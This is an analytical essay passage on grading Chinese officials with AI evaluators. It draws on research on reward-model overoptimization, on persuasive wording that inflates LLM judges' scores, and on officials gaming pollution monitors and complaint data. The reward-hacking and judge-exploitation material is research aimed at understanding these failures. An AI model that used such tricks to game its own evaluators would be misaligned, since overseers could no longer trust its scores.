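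But people don't need thousands of trials. Lin can learn from her colleagues and think about what a language model is likely to reward. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover deliberate manipulation, because their models weren't capable enough for it, and they warn that their formulas may not hold once models are. Officials are capable of it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording could raise model judges' scores for wrong maths solutions by up to 8 per cent on average. An official who starts with such tricks could skip the phase in which her work improves.

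The threat of punishment works in the other direction. A model in training loses only a few points for trying a false claim, while an official who invents water tests may lose her job or go to prison. Developers sometimes penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour, and in the 2022 experiment this had about the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early. That penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones, whereas punishment for fraud discourages fake water tests and leaves Lin free to repair pipes. But punishment for fraud doesn't deter officials from polishing their reports, because that is legal.

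Weaker rewards would also have an effect similar to stopping early. The province would be less likely to pass the turning point, but it might stop before making improvements that stronger rewards would have produced.

### Updating the evaluator

A province could replace its evaluator periodically. Inspectors could check a sample of recent files, including those that officials had written to please the current evaluator, and the province could train a new one on the results. Gao and colleagues calculated that regular updates should help. Under simplifying assumptions, moving a model a distance d from its starting point in k stages, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final quality.

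Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this over four rounds, again with a larger model as the gold standard. In each round, they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers and trained a new reward model. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank, and it shrank most when they kept the comparisons from every round instead of only the latest. But the gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every setup they tried.

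Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they reset the writing model to its original state at the start of each round. When they continued with a model that had already overoptimized, it often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A province can't reset its officials. If they have spent five years learning to write for the old evaluator, they will still have those habits when a new one replaces it. New recruits would arrive without the habits, but they would learn from older colleagues. Unlike the models in the experiment, though, officials can read an announcement that the rules have changed and act on it the next day. Their habits may therefore be easier to change, at least where they believe the announcement.

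Provinces also have a cost advantage over developers. Developers often train against weak judges because they need a verdict on every answer at every training step. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one they trained against. A province with 5,000 officials needs only 5,000 final verdicts a year and could afford the best model available to it, even if each file took several readings. Stronger judges were harder to exploit in nearly all of these experiments, so buying the cheapest evaluator would be a poor way for a government to save money.

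A province can't tell from its evaluator's verdicts when it has passed the turning point, even if the evaluator is strong. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked. A province that looked only at these verdicts could likewise see its officials' files improve every year, before and after the turning point.

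## How people behave and write when an AI judges them

People who hear that an AI will judge them can immediately act on their existing ideas about what it rewards, even if those ideas are wrong. Researchers have studied this in job applicants, online workers and programmers, but not yet in officials.

### The AI assessment effect

In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They found that people who expect an AI to assess them present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, and they call this the AI assessment effect.

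In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. The researchers told half that an AI would assess how they approached an unspecified task, and the other half that a person would. On 7-point scales, the AI group described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). The shift is modest. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person facing the AI would give the more analytical self-description roughly 62 per cent of the time.

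Participants also thought that an AI would give much more weight to analytical traits than a human assessor would (5.79 against 4.19). To test whether this belief caused the shift, the researchers tried to change it. They asked people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, with admission to a research pool depending on the result. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median was 19 for people facing an algorithm and 20 for those facing a person. Another group also faced the algorithm, but first had to write down a reason why it might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. This reversed the effect. Their median was 21, so they presented themselves as less analytical than the people facing a human.

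So people were adapting to the evaluator they imagined. Goergen and colleagues didn't test whether a real AI gives better marks to analytical self-descriptions, and they note that people's belief about what AI favors may be wrong. In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), De Bellis says, "We become what we believe AI wants to see: analytical, rule-compliant, predictable." Of these three traits, the experiments mainly support the first.

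An official who guesses wrong about what the AI rewards gains nothing and makes her file less informative. Lin might fill her report with leakage tables and leave out the villages' dispute she settled because she assumes the AI will ignore it, when the province's model might have given her credit for it. In exploratory results, people facing an AI also played down their creativity, risk-taking, effort, and ethical and social considerations. The cadre regulation includes virtue and diligence among the qualities to be assessed, so officials with the same beliefs about AI might hide some of the qualities the party says it wants.

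Another study tested whether the shift could change who gets selected. 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and many of them faced a different assessor the second time. In the first round, the average analytical score was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. People adjusted their answers for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI. The researchers then imagined an employer who accepts anyone scoring above 6, and found that 27 per cent of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Few employers would select on one self-rating, and some of these people would probably have crossed the cut-off anyway, because answers vary from one occasion to the next. But a small average shift can change many outcomes when many people are near a cut-off, as they may be in a system with four grades.

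Among 1,166 Americans chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, the effect did not vary detectably with knowledge of AI, attitudes towards it or daily use of it, but it was stronger among younger people. Human involvement weakened the effect somewhat. When the researchers said an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision, the median rank total was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a human alone. China's guidelines, under which models only support human decisions, would put officials in roughly this middle position.

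Most participants were online workers who spent a few minutes describing themselves, with little at stake. In a pilot with freelancers applying for a real event-planning job, those who expected an AI assessor also described themselves as more analytical (4.41 versus 4.02), but the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment. Officials have far more to gain from adapting, but a year of records limits how freely they can redescribe themselves.

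### Paid work for a human or an AI grader

People may describe themselves differently to an AI and still do the same work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested this in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. In November 2024, they had 208 American online workers write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 everyday pictures. They told half the workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the other half that a human would. Both groups saw the same criteria, that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Workers earned $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent for its picture. ChatGPT and three graduate students then marked all the captions out of 9.

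| | Writing for ChatGPT | Writing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1 per cent | 10.4 per cent |
| ChatGPT's average mark | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Human graders' average mark | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People writing for ChatGPT produced more text in less time. They also pasted text about twice as often, which the researchers treat as a sign that they used outside tools such as chatbots.

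Oddly, each group got better marks, relative to the other group, from the grader it wasn't writing for. Knowing their evaluator had helped the Chinese graduates, who had months to learn what their supervisors liked, but here it brought a small disadvantage with both ChatGPT and the humans. The captioners could only guess what their grader liked, because their bonuses depended on a ranking against everyone else's captions. Almog and colleagues suspect that people writing for a human expected the grader to prefer concise text. In fact, 100 extra characters went with about 1 more point from the human graders and only half a point from ChatGPT. Officials might make similar mistakes in the first year of AI evaluation, but they would have time to correct them.

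It is less clear whether the work got worse. After adjusting for length, both kinds of grader rated the captions written for ChatGPT lower, by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations. But writing more was part of how people responded to ChatGPT, and someone who wanted fuller captions might accept lower ratings to get them. Without the adjustment, the human graders slightly preferred the ChatGPT group's captions, because they gave higher marks to pasted text and that group pasted more. People who typed their own captions also spent about the same time on them whichever grader they were writing for.

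Chance may explain more of the difference in pasting than the number of captions suggests, because 26 workers did roughly three quarters of all the pasting. Each of them pasted text in at least 18 of their 20 captions, and the gap between the groups is equivalent to about ten such workers.

Workers also said they would feel happier about a high mark from a human than from ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 on a 5-point scale). If officials feel the same way, a province that replaces a superior's praise with a model's grade could lose some of the effort that the praise had motivated. But the captioning session lasted 75 minutes and paid at most $20 in bonuses, and an official whose promotion depends on the grade has other reasons to care about it.

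### Programmers and an AI reviewer

On GitHub, a site where programmers work together on software, contributors propose changes to a project and its maintainers decide whether to accept them. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, a language model that comments on proposed changes. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) covers two years of real work and compares 689 maintainers who started using Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who did not.

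In the first month, people sent maintainers who had the AI reviewer many more proposed changes. The number then fell, eventually below that of the comparison group. The changes also became smaller, with 14 per cent fewer added lines and 34 per cent fewer altered files. Meanwhile, automated accounts, mostly simple programs that follow fixed rules, submitted steadily more changes.

Contributors may have been making their changes smaller to suit the AI reviewer. Xu and colleagues found that maintainers accepted AI-reviewed changes of average size faster than others, and that this advantage shrank as changes got larger. But small changes are easier for humans to check too, so the shift could be an improvement. Maintainers had also chosen whether to use the tool and still made the final decisions, so the shift is hard to attribute to AI judgment alone. The study is more useful as a warning that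 a province could misread a short pilot, since the first month's results alone would have suggested that AI review encourages people to contribute.

### When a good report is evidence of good work

An AI evaluator of officials would spend much of its time reading what officials have written. A good report is evidence of good work only if it is harder to produce without that work. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued more generally that an action can reveal a hidden quality if people who lack the quality find the action too difficult or expensive.

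Suppose that a detailed, convincing annual report improves an official's prospects by as much as 40 hours of her time is worth. A well-run bureau can write one in 10 hours because it has the repair logs and test results to hand. A badly run bureau needs 60 hours, because its staff have to invent projects and make the details fit together. Only the well-run bureaus will bother, so a detailed report is good evidence. In general, it works as evidence when

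cost to a well-run bureau < benefit of a good report < cost to a badly run bureau

which in this case is 10 < 40 < 60.

Now suppose a language model cuts the writing time to 1 hour for the well-run bureau and 3 hours for the other. Both are far below 40, so every bureau submits a convincing report and the evaluator learns nothing from it. If the model had instead cut the times to 1 hour and 45 hours, a convincing report would be as informative as before and much less work for honest officials. Faster writing is therefore harmful only when officials can also quickly write convincing reports about work that nobody did.

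### What happened to job applications

Employers post small jobs on Freelancer.com, and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs there between 2021 and mid-2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how closely each one addressed the job.

Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote more closely tailored ones and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024, that value had fallen to about $15, and a higher score no longer predicted that the freelancer would do the job well. The freelancing site had by then introduced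 its own AI writing tool. Proposals that took one minute scored about 5.5 on average before ChatGPT and about 11 with the tool. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and real proposals still carried some information in 2024.

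Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same tool in April 2023. Afterwards, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the freelancer fell by 52 per cent. Freelancers whose earlier letters had been less tailored gained the most from the tool. Employers began to rely more on the site's reputation scores, which summarise past work, and the correlation between those scores and employer contact rose by 22 per cent. The study found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs. Both studies use data from the same website, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had studied different markets.

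If provincial evaluators also stopped trusting reports, they would probably turn to officials' track records. This could favour people who had already held good posts, just when the party wants seniority to count for less.

The loss of information may be smaller for officials than for freelancers. A freelancer writes to a stranger about work she hasn't done yet, while Lin's report describes last year's work, and her superior may already know some of it. Lin could also lose her job for lying. But a model that has only Lin's file depends on her writing more than her superior does.

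Making reports easier to write would also make some verdicts fairer. With a language model, Lin could have turned her thin, late report into a full one in an afternoon. If skill at writing reports has little to do with skill at running a bureau, helping all officials write equally well removes an error from the evaluator's verdicts. On Freelancer.com, the quality of a proposal did reflect the quality of the worker, so losing that signal mattered. I know of no comparable measurement for officials' reports.

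### Officials who let a model write

Chinese officials padded their reports long before language models existed. *给“形式主义”画画像*, a set of disciplinary cases on a Peking University website, describes a city's poverty-relief office that had to explain in December 2017 how it would fix problems that party inspectors had found. The staff member who drafted the report copied empty phrases from the internet for two of the problems, and his director signed it without checking it properly. The following April, the drafter received a formal warning talk and the director a reprimand. Copied phrases can be traced with a search engine, but a language model would have written new ones that mentioned the city by name, leaving no original to find.

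Another case concerns group-chat messages, which an AI evaluator might also read. A subdistrict had a month to deal with polluting workshops. Whenever the district sent a reminder to the chat, officials replied that they had received it and arranged the work. Half a year later, nobody had done anything. When investigators came, the officials scrolled through screenshots to show that they had passed on the instructions, but they couldn't say what had changed. An evaluator that read only the chat would have seen officials responding promptly and appearing to follow instructions.

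Businesses were selling AI-written reports by 2023. Haixia Dushibao (2023), a Fujian newspaper, interviewed an executive at a Wuhan company that writes reports for public institutions, state firms, universities and hospitals. She said the company had delivered 260,000 reports the year before and expected to deliver about 350,000 that year with a smaller staff, and she attributed much of this to AI. *AI代写年终总结*, a newspaper report from January 2024, describes an online shop that charged 5.2 yuan for AI-written texts, including employees' year-end work summaries, and had made more than 600 sales. When the reporter requested a summary for a whole work unit, the shop asked whether 2,000 characters would be enough. It is not known how many of the buyers were officials.

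Since then, governments have encouraged their staff to use such models. TRT World reported in February 2025 that the party chief of Zhengzhou, a provincial capital, had asked officials to use AI models in governance, and that the city's political research office had handed out a training manual. Officials in Laibin, a smaller southern city, were similarly encouraged. The instructions were about using DeepSeek to help with analysis and decisions, but an official who uses the model for advice can also ask it to write a report.

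South China Morning Post's *China’s bureaucrats turn to AI, handwriting robots to cope with official paperwork* reports that some officials were caught when superiors noticed that their handwritten reports looked suspiciously uniform or had suddenly improved. A handwritten report used to be some evidence of effort because writing by hand takes time. Handwriting robots remove that evidence, just as chatbots do for prose. But sudden improvement is a poor test, because it also catches people whose writing has actually improved and misses anyone who has used a robot from the start.

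Ai (2025), a commentator for the *Hubei Daily*, a party newspaper, attacked AI-written reports as "new eight-legged essays", a reference to the rigid essay form of the old imperial examinations. Ai wrote that some offices used AI to write up field research and invented cases about people's livelihoods to go with it. Others submitted long work reports that were vague about solutions, or used AI to present the same material as a film, a slide show and a brochure. Ai names no offices and gives no figures, so it is unclear how common these practices are. But Ai also complained that the reports looked well organised and were full of stock phrases, which suggests that some human readers can still recognise AI's writing style.

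### Discounting style and asking for detail

A defender of AI evaluation can reply that the evaluator doesn't have to reward polish. The province could instruct it to ignore fluency and length and look for dates, sums and places that someone could check. China's leaders already want something like this from human writers. *整治形式主义为基层减负若干规定*, the central rules against pointless paperwork, generally limit local and departmental documents to 5,000 characters and require them to get straight to the point.

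This would help against some padding, but ignoring polish did not protect employers on Freelancer.com. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for a freelancer whose proposal engaged with the job, but not detectably more for good grammar, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills. A language model can tailor a proposal to the job as easily as it can correct the grammar. Style may also affect a model's judgments. Xu and colleagues cite research on scientific peer review in which people could manipulate AI reviewers' scores by using AI to reword text superficially.

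Asking for detail would catch only half of what Ai complains about. An evaluator that rewards specifics will rightly mark down a report that turns vague when it reaches solutions. But an invented case can be as detailed as a true one, and a model can supply twenty details in the time an honest official needs to look up one repair log.

Detail is still worth asking for because it can expose a lie. If Lin writes that maintenance has improved, nobody can prove her wrong, but if she writes that her crews replaced 340 metres of pipe along the market street in May, someone can go and look. Suppose a false claim of this kind is worth 40 hours of work to her, and getting caught would set her back the equivalent of 2,000 hours. The lie is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 2 per cent. Even if writing takes no effort, a small risk of discovery can deter a badly run bureau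 from submitting a convincing false report. If nobody ever checks, Lin can claim the 340 metres by having the model add one sentence, and an evaluator that rewards detail will give her a better grade for it.

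## Whether the evaluator can check the record against the world

An AI evaluator can check Lin's claim about the 340 metres of pipe against the supplier's invoices, flow meter readings and complaints from the market street, if the province provides them. It can do the same for every claim in every file, which no team of inspectors has time for. This is the best reply to the pessimists, because most of the tricks available to Lin involve changing documents, and rewriting a report gains her very little if her grade depends on how the water flows.

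### Degrees of independence

Independent evidence has to be outside the official's control, but control is a matter of degree. An official who doesn't write a record may still be able to tamper with it, lean on the person who keeps it, or clean up the one spot that it measures. These are the main sources for a file like Lin's, roughly from the most to the least under her control:

| Source | Who produces it | What Lin could still do |
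|---|---|---|
| Her own reports | Lin and her staff | Write whatever she likes |
| Subordinates' messages | People whose careers depend on her | Tell them what to write, or discuss problems only by telephone |
| Citizens' complaints | Residents, through a government hotline | Talk callers out of complaining, or get complaints filed under another office |
| Procurement and bank records | Suppliers, banks and the finance office | Split contracts or collude with a supplier |
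| Sensors | Instruments and the people who maintain them | Tamper with an instrument, or improve conditions only around it |
| Satellite images | Space agencies and research groups | Very little |

The order can change with details such as who runs the source. A flow meter that Lin's staff maintain is less independent than a complaint to a hotline that the province runs. The most independent sources also tend to cover the least of her job. A satellite, for example, can't measure a leak under the market street.

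### What happened when China automated its pollution monitors

Air pollution monitoring in China is the best test of what independent evidence can achieve. The central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental goals since 2005, but for years the cities reported their own pollution readings. Between 2012 and 2014 the government automated the monitors in three waves of cities, leaving local officials with almost no way to alter the data directly.

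Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to estimate how much the cities had been hiding. They worked out from news reports when each of 123 cities automated its monitors, then compared the levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) reported at 654 stations before and after that date. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. New monitors don't make the air dirtier, so the jump has to come from the measuring or the reporting.

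If the automated readings were right, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution (1 − 1/1.35 = 0.26). The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that the estimated change was positive in more than 70 per cent of the 123 cities, with a statistically significant increase in 33. If every city had reported honestly, one would expect about half of the estimates to be positive and only about three to be significant increases. Falsification was therefore common, but the central government couldn't have corrected for it by adding 35 per cent to every city's figures, because its size varied and some cities may not have falsified at all.

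New instruments might also read higher than old ones, which would explain part of the jump. But that should raise readings by similar amounts everywhere, so it doesn't explain the differences between cities well.

An AI evaluator reading those cities' files before automation would have had little chance of noticing the problem. A city's plans, reports and speeches would presumably all have used the same false readings and so agreed with one another. An instrument that the city couldn't edit was more useful here than additional documents would have been. Residents seem not to have known about the false readings either, because online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation.

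### Cleaning the air around the monitor

Once automated monitoring stopped officials from changing the readings, some reduced pollution near the monitors instead. In *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, a 2025 summary of their 2024 study, Yang, Lin and colleagues used satellite data to estimate pollution across China. After automation, air within 3 kilometres of a monitor became 3.2 per cent cleaner than air in unmonitored areas, although the two had followed similar trends before. For cities as a whole, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance.

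The cities did little to hide what they were doing. Yang and colleagues found 121 government documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near the monitors, such as limits on coal, traffic restrictions and dust control. Satellite data also showed less industrial activity and more humid air near the monitors. The humidity fits with officials having water sprayed there. The pattern was stronger in cities that had manipulated data before automation and in cities whose leaders were more likely than usual to be promoted.

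The national network has 1,497 stations for 367 cities, or about four per city. The area within 3 kilometres of four stations is at most 113 square kilometres, while a Chinese city and its surrounding counties often cover thousands. Cleaning up only the areas around the stations therefore costs much less than cleaning up the whole city.

Officials have done the same with rivers, where a monitoring station can only measure pollution that comes from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang) uses this to compare factories on either side of a station. Those just upstream emitted 57 per cent less pollution than those just downstream and were 24 per cent less productive, according to *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC). An earlier presentation of the research, *Environmental Regulation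 and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018), includes an internal order from December 2017 in which a city government told listed polluting firms to shut until the readings at the city's three monitoring stations met the national standard.

Factories can exploit the timing of measurements as well as their location. In *Pollution in the Rain*, Zhao and Yuan (2026) studied daily readings from 147 automated river stations. After heavy rain, pollution fell where there was little industry upstream, as expected from dilution, but rose where there was a lot. Some factories were storing untreated wastewater in dry weather and releasing it during storms, when the extra water kept pollution in the river below the level that triggers an alarm. They estimate that these releases were large enough to offset 43 per cent of the national target for reducing this kind of industrial pollution between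 2016 and 2020. Local officials would have received credit for the clean readings, although it was the factories that cheated.

All this gaming has moved to a new target, as the pessimists predict, but with air pollution it also seems to have shrunk. Before automation, cities could cut their reported pollution by a quarter without cleaning anything. Afterwards, the average distortion near the monitors was about 3 per cent, and people living there did breathe cleaner air. The two figures come from different measurements and can't be compared exactly, but the difference is large.

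### Winning over the people who run the monitors

Automated monitors still need someone to clean and repair them. City environmental bureaus did this at first, and some of their staff used their access to tamper with the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out again when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the central government handed nearly all the national stations to six private firms. It paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces, to make them less likely to form close ties with local officials.

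Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that many cities formed ties with the firms anyway. A city could still hire any of the six firms for other work, such as running extra monitors in its industrial zones. After the reform, the chance that a city gave a contract in any one quarter to the firm that ran its national stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms. The base rate was 12.5 per cent. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

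When a city signed such a contract, the pollution readings from its stations fell, but satellite estimates for the same places did not. The city also acted against fewer polluting factories near the stations. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the damage was 65 to 130 per cent of the improvement the reform had brought in these cities.

Yang (2026), who led the study on cleaning near monitors, is not fully convinced. *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* notes that the satellite estimates are averages over a radius of 10 kilometres. If a city moves polluting work from beside the station to 5 kilometres away, the station's readings will fall while the satellite average stays the same, as would happen if someone had tampered with the station. A city might also hire the firm that already runs its stations because that is convenient. Yang still thinks the reform helped, since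 tampering, which used to be free, now costs a city a real contract.

Some tampering certainly happened. Yang describes how people in the city of Linfen in 2018 blocked air inlets, sprayed water on sensors and restarted equipment at night, which lowered the readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff from the private firm.

Fisman and colleagues found the pattern by comparing contracts, station readings and satellite estimates. An AI evaluator with access to the government's databases could make such comparisons every month for every city, but it would need to know where each dataset came from. Fisman and colleagues chose not to use a more detailed set of pollution maps because the maps combined satellite images with readings from the ground stations. An evaluator that used those maps to check the stations would partly be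 checking the stations' readings against themselves.

A mismatch between records is only a reason to investigate. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains why even accurate systems for finding dissidents mostly flag innocent people. If one person in 10,000 is a real threat and the system is 99 per cent accurate, only about 1 per cent of those it flags will be threats. Alerts about officials would be more reliable because falsification is much more common than dissent. If 33 of 123 cities falsify their figures and a test correctly classifies 90 per cent of both falsifying and honest cities, it will flag about 30 falsifying cities and 9 honest ones. About three-quarters of the alerts would be correct, which is enough to guide inspections but not to justify dismissing officials.

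### Complaints as evidence and as targets

Sensors don't record most of what officials do. For roads, heating, rubbish and rude clerks, the nearest substitute is a complaint from someone affected, since residents know, for example, whether the water is running. Chinese cities collect complaints through the 12345 hotline and apps, and the Beijing Municipal Government promotes the hotline data as a tool for diagnosing a city's problems.

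The data soon became a way of rating officials too. Under a reform that began in 2019, Beijing scores its districts and neighbourhoods on how many complaints they respond to, how many they resolve and how many callers say they are satisfied. In *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*, Soon Kueh describes a similar development in Shenzhen, which merged 537 complaint channels into one. Officials there can use its data to show their superiors that they have met their targets. Their slogan is to fix things before anyone complains.

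These rates are still narrow metrics, even though citizens supply the data. Suppose Lin receives 60 complaints about bills, which take 2 hours each to settle, and 40 about weak pressure, which take 50 hours each. Her staff have 500 hours. If they spend all of it on the pressure complaints, they settle 10 complaints out of 100. If they start with the bills, they settle all 60 in 120 hours and then 7 of the pressure complaints, so her resolution rate is 67 per cent instead of 10. The billing complaints may deserve quick answers, but the rate gives her a strong reason to leave the pressure complaints until last.

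A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret, because a county with few complaints may have good water or residents who have given up complaining. Soon Kueh notes that people can complain fairly safely about small matters, but that complaints that threaten powerful local officials carry a high risk. According to reports from 2012, local interceptors earned 200 yuan a day for each petitioner they kept from reaching Beijing. The most serious complaints about an official are therefore among the least likely to end up in the file.

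AI now helps sort the complaints. Thome describes a hotline in Guiyang that uses DeepSeek, and the Guangzhou Municipal Government credits the same model and other new technologies with shorter waits for callers. In Shenzhen's Futian district, the share of requests sorted into the right category rose from 70 to 95 per cent, according to the district's own figures, reported by Sixth Tone. If Lin's county made the same improvement, misfiled complaints would fall from 150 in every 500 to 25, and she would be blamed for fewer of other people's mistakes. A model could also recognise that 40 calls concern a single burst main.

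But the sorting determines whose record a complaint counts against. If Lin can persuade the city to file complaints about brown water under "building maintenance", her record improves even though the water is still brown. A category also applies to everyone, so winning one argument about it could help her for years.

Callers also adapt their wording. *Definition and criteria for determining the discursive strategies appearing in citizen complaints*, an appendix to research on 12345 calls, lists ways people frame their requests, such as presenting themselves as vulnerable or appealing to higher authorities. If a model judges urgency from the wording, callers who know how to phrase a request will get help first. An official whose residents make dramatic complaints could then look worse than a colleague whose district has pipes in the same condition but whose residents complain more calmly.

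### Conduct that leaves no trace

Some important conduct produces no independent evidence. Suppose one of Lin's engineers notices a crack in a reservoir valve but says nothing because his last warning annoyed her. If the valve holds, the bureau's file looks the same as it would if the valve were sound. Even if the valve fails, the evaluator can't tell whether anyone had noticed the crack. More data would help only if someone had inspected the valve and recorded the result.

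Good conduct can be invisible too. The province might order every county to connect 1,000 new households by October. Lin knows that the old mains would burst under the load, so she connects 600 and lets paperwork delay the rest. The mains hold, and the evidence, all of it accurate, shows an official who missed her target for no apparent reason. She could explain herself in her report, but she would be admitting to the kind of quiet disobedience that the party wants to remove "two-faced" officials for.

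During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount. If an official elsewhere received a similar request and never acted on it, the only result would be that some codes stayed green, like everyone else's, so no evaluator could give that official credit.

Keeping more records could even make this kind of restraint rarer. If the evaluator read every message and transcribed every call, an official who now softens a harmful order by word of mouth would have to do so where the evaluator could see it.

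### How much of a result belongs to one official

Even when the evidence about a result is perfect, someone has to decide who caused it, as the party's own assessment rules recognise. In Zhao and Yuan's study of rivers, for example, heavy rain lowered pollution where there was little industry, so an official there could look better after a wet year without doing anything.

The size of the problem depends on how much officials affect results compared with luck. Suppose differences between officials account for a fifth of the yearly variation in water quality, and weather, neighbours and inherited pipes account for the rest. If Lin's county improves by 10 points more than average in one year, the best estimate is that she contributed 2 of them. If it averages the same lead over four years, and luck is different each year, officials account for half of the variation in the four-year average,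 so the best estimate rises to 5 points. But inherited pipes are the same every year and don't average out, and many officials change posts before four years have passed.

Comparing Lin with neighbouring counties removes the effect of the weather they share, but it also gives her a reason to make the neighbours look worse. If she pushes a polluting factory across the county border, her own readings improve and the average she has to beat gets worse.

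A language model might do better than a fixed formula here, because it can read that a drought began in May or that Lin's predecessor had postponed repairs for ten years. But it also has to estimate how the county would have done under someone else, which no record shows. For that it has to rely on explanations, and Lin writes many of them. She can't change the water tests, but she can attribute the bad ones to the drought and the good ones to her maintenance plan. So an official can game the explanation of the results even when the evidence of them is independent. Outside records such as rainfall data would limit what she could claim, but they wouldn't establish how much of the improvement she caused.

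### Whose judgment counts as correct

The evaluator also needs a standard for what counts as good. A satellite can show that a county has built a grand square, but deciding whether the square should help or hurt the county head's career takes judgment. If a province trains or tests its evaluator on examples, the standard becomes the judgment of whoever supplies the correct answers. In an autocracy, the obvious sources of those answers are past promotions and leaders' opinions.

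If earlier committees promoted officials for growth, connections and loud declarations of loyalty, a model trained on those promotions will learn to reward signs of all three, including signs that nobody on the committees could have named. A model trained on promotion records in 2018 would have counted Zheng Junkang, the party secretary behind Liuzhou's unfinished railway, as a success, six years before a court sent him to prison.

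Leaders could instead rate a sample of files themselves, but they will tend to approve files that agree with what they already believe. Lin at least knows some things about the pipes that could contradict her superior. A model trained to predict her superior's approval will share his errors. The usual test of a model judge measures how well it agrees with the human rater, so the model would look excellent despite them.

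Developers also adjust the underlying model to fit political limits. Kris Li, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, reports that Chinese developers typically need only weeks to adjust how a newly released model handles prohibited topics. An evaluator built on such a model might mark an honest report about a protest as faulty.

Training the AI on outcomes, such as water tests and hospital deaths, would avoid copying old favouritism. But someone would have to choose the outcomes and decide how much each mattered, and those choices would reflect the leaders' priorities too.

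Accurate data can't correct a mistaken standard. Chinese officials enforced strict Covid controls for nearly three years, and an evaluator that followed the central government's priorities in early 2022 would have rated strict enforcement highly. Protests broke out across the country that November, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. An election, a critical newspaper or a court ruling against the government might have revealed earlier that the policy was doing more harm than leaders believed. Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe how officials change the data to suit the standard. Officials may hide incidents when leaders ask for stability and exaggerate threats when leaders ask for vigilance, and AI can make the distorted results look authoritative.

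### Whether rulers allow such checks

A ruler who wants accurate information has good reason to allow independent checks. False pollution readings deceived the central government along with everyone else, so it couldn't address pollution it didn't know about.

China's government has acted on this reasoning several times. It automated the monitors, took the stations away from the cities, and in 2016 began moving environmental agencies from county to city control. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources*, which combines national data with fieldwork in five provinces, argues that the 2016 change can reduce air pollution, more because it weakens local elites' hold over the agencies than because it gives the agencies better resources. Scholars at universities in mainland China have also been able to publish unflattering research on the monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, for example,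 has three authors, two of them at mainland universities.

Public access to records can also shrink. The government's procurement database used to show nearly all contracts since 2015, but in 2024 the government limited public access to the most recent three years. Fisman and colleagues had already collected their data, but repeating their study would now be much harder. Some remaining checks are also weak. Zhao and Yuan found that factories stopped releasing wastewater during rain while central inspectors were in town, then resumed within a month.

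Democracies have this problem too. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with signs that local agencies were switching monitors off strategically. In both countries, researchers could expose local officials, but an autocracy mostly lacks people who can expose the national leadership and keep their jobs.

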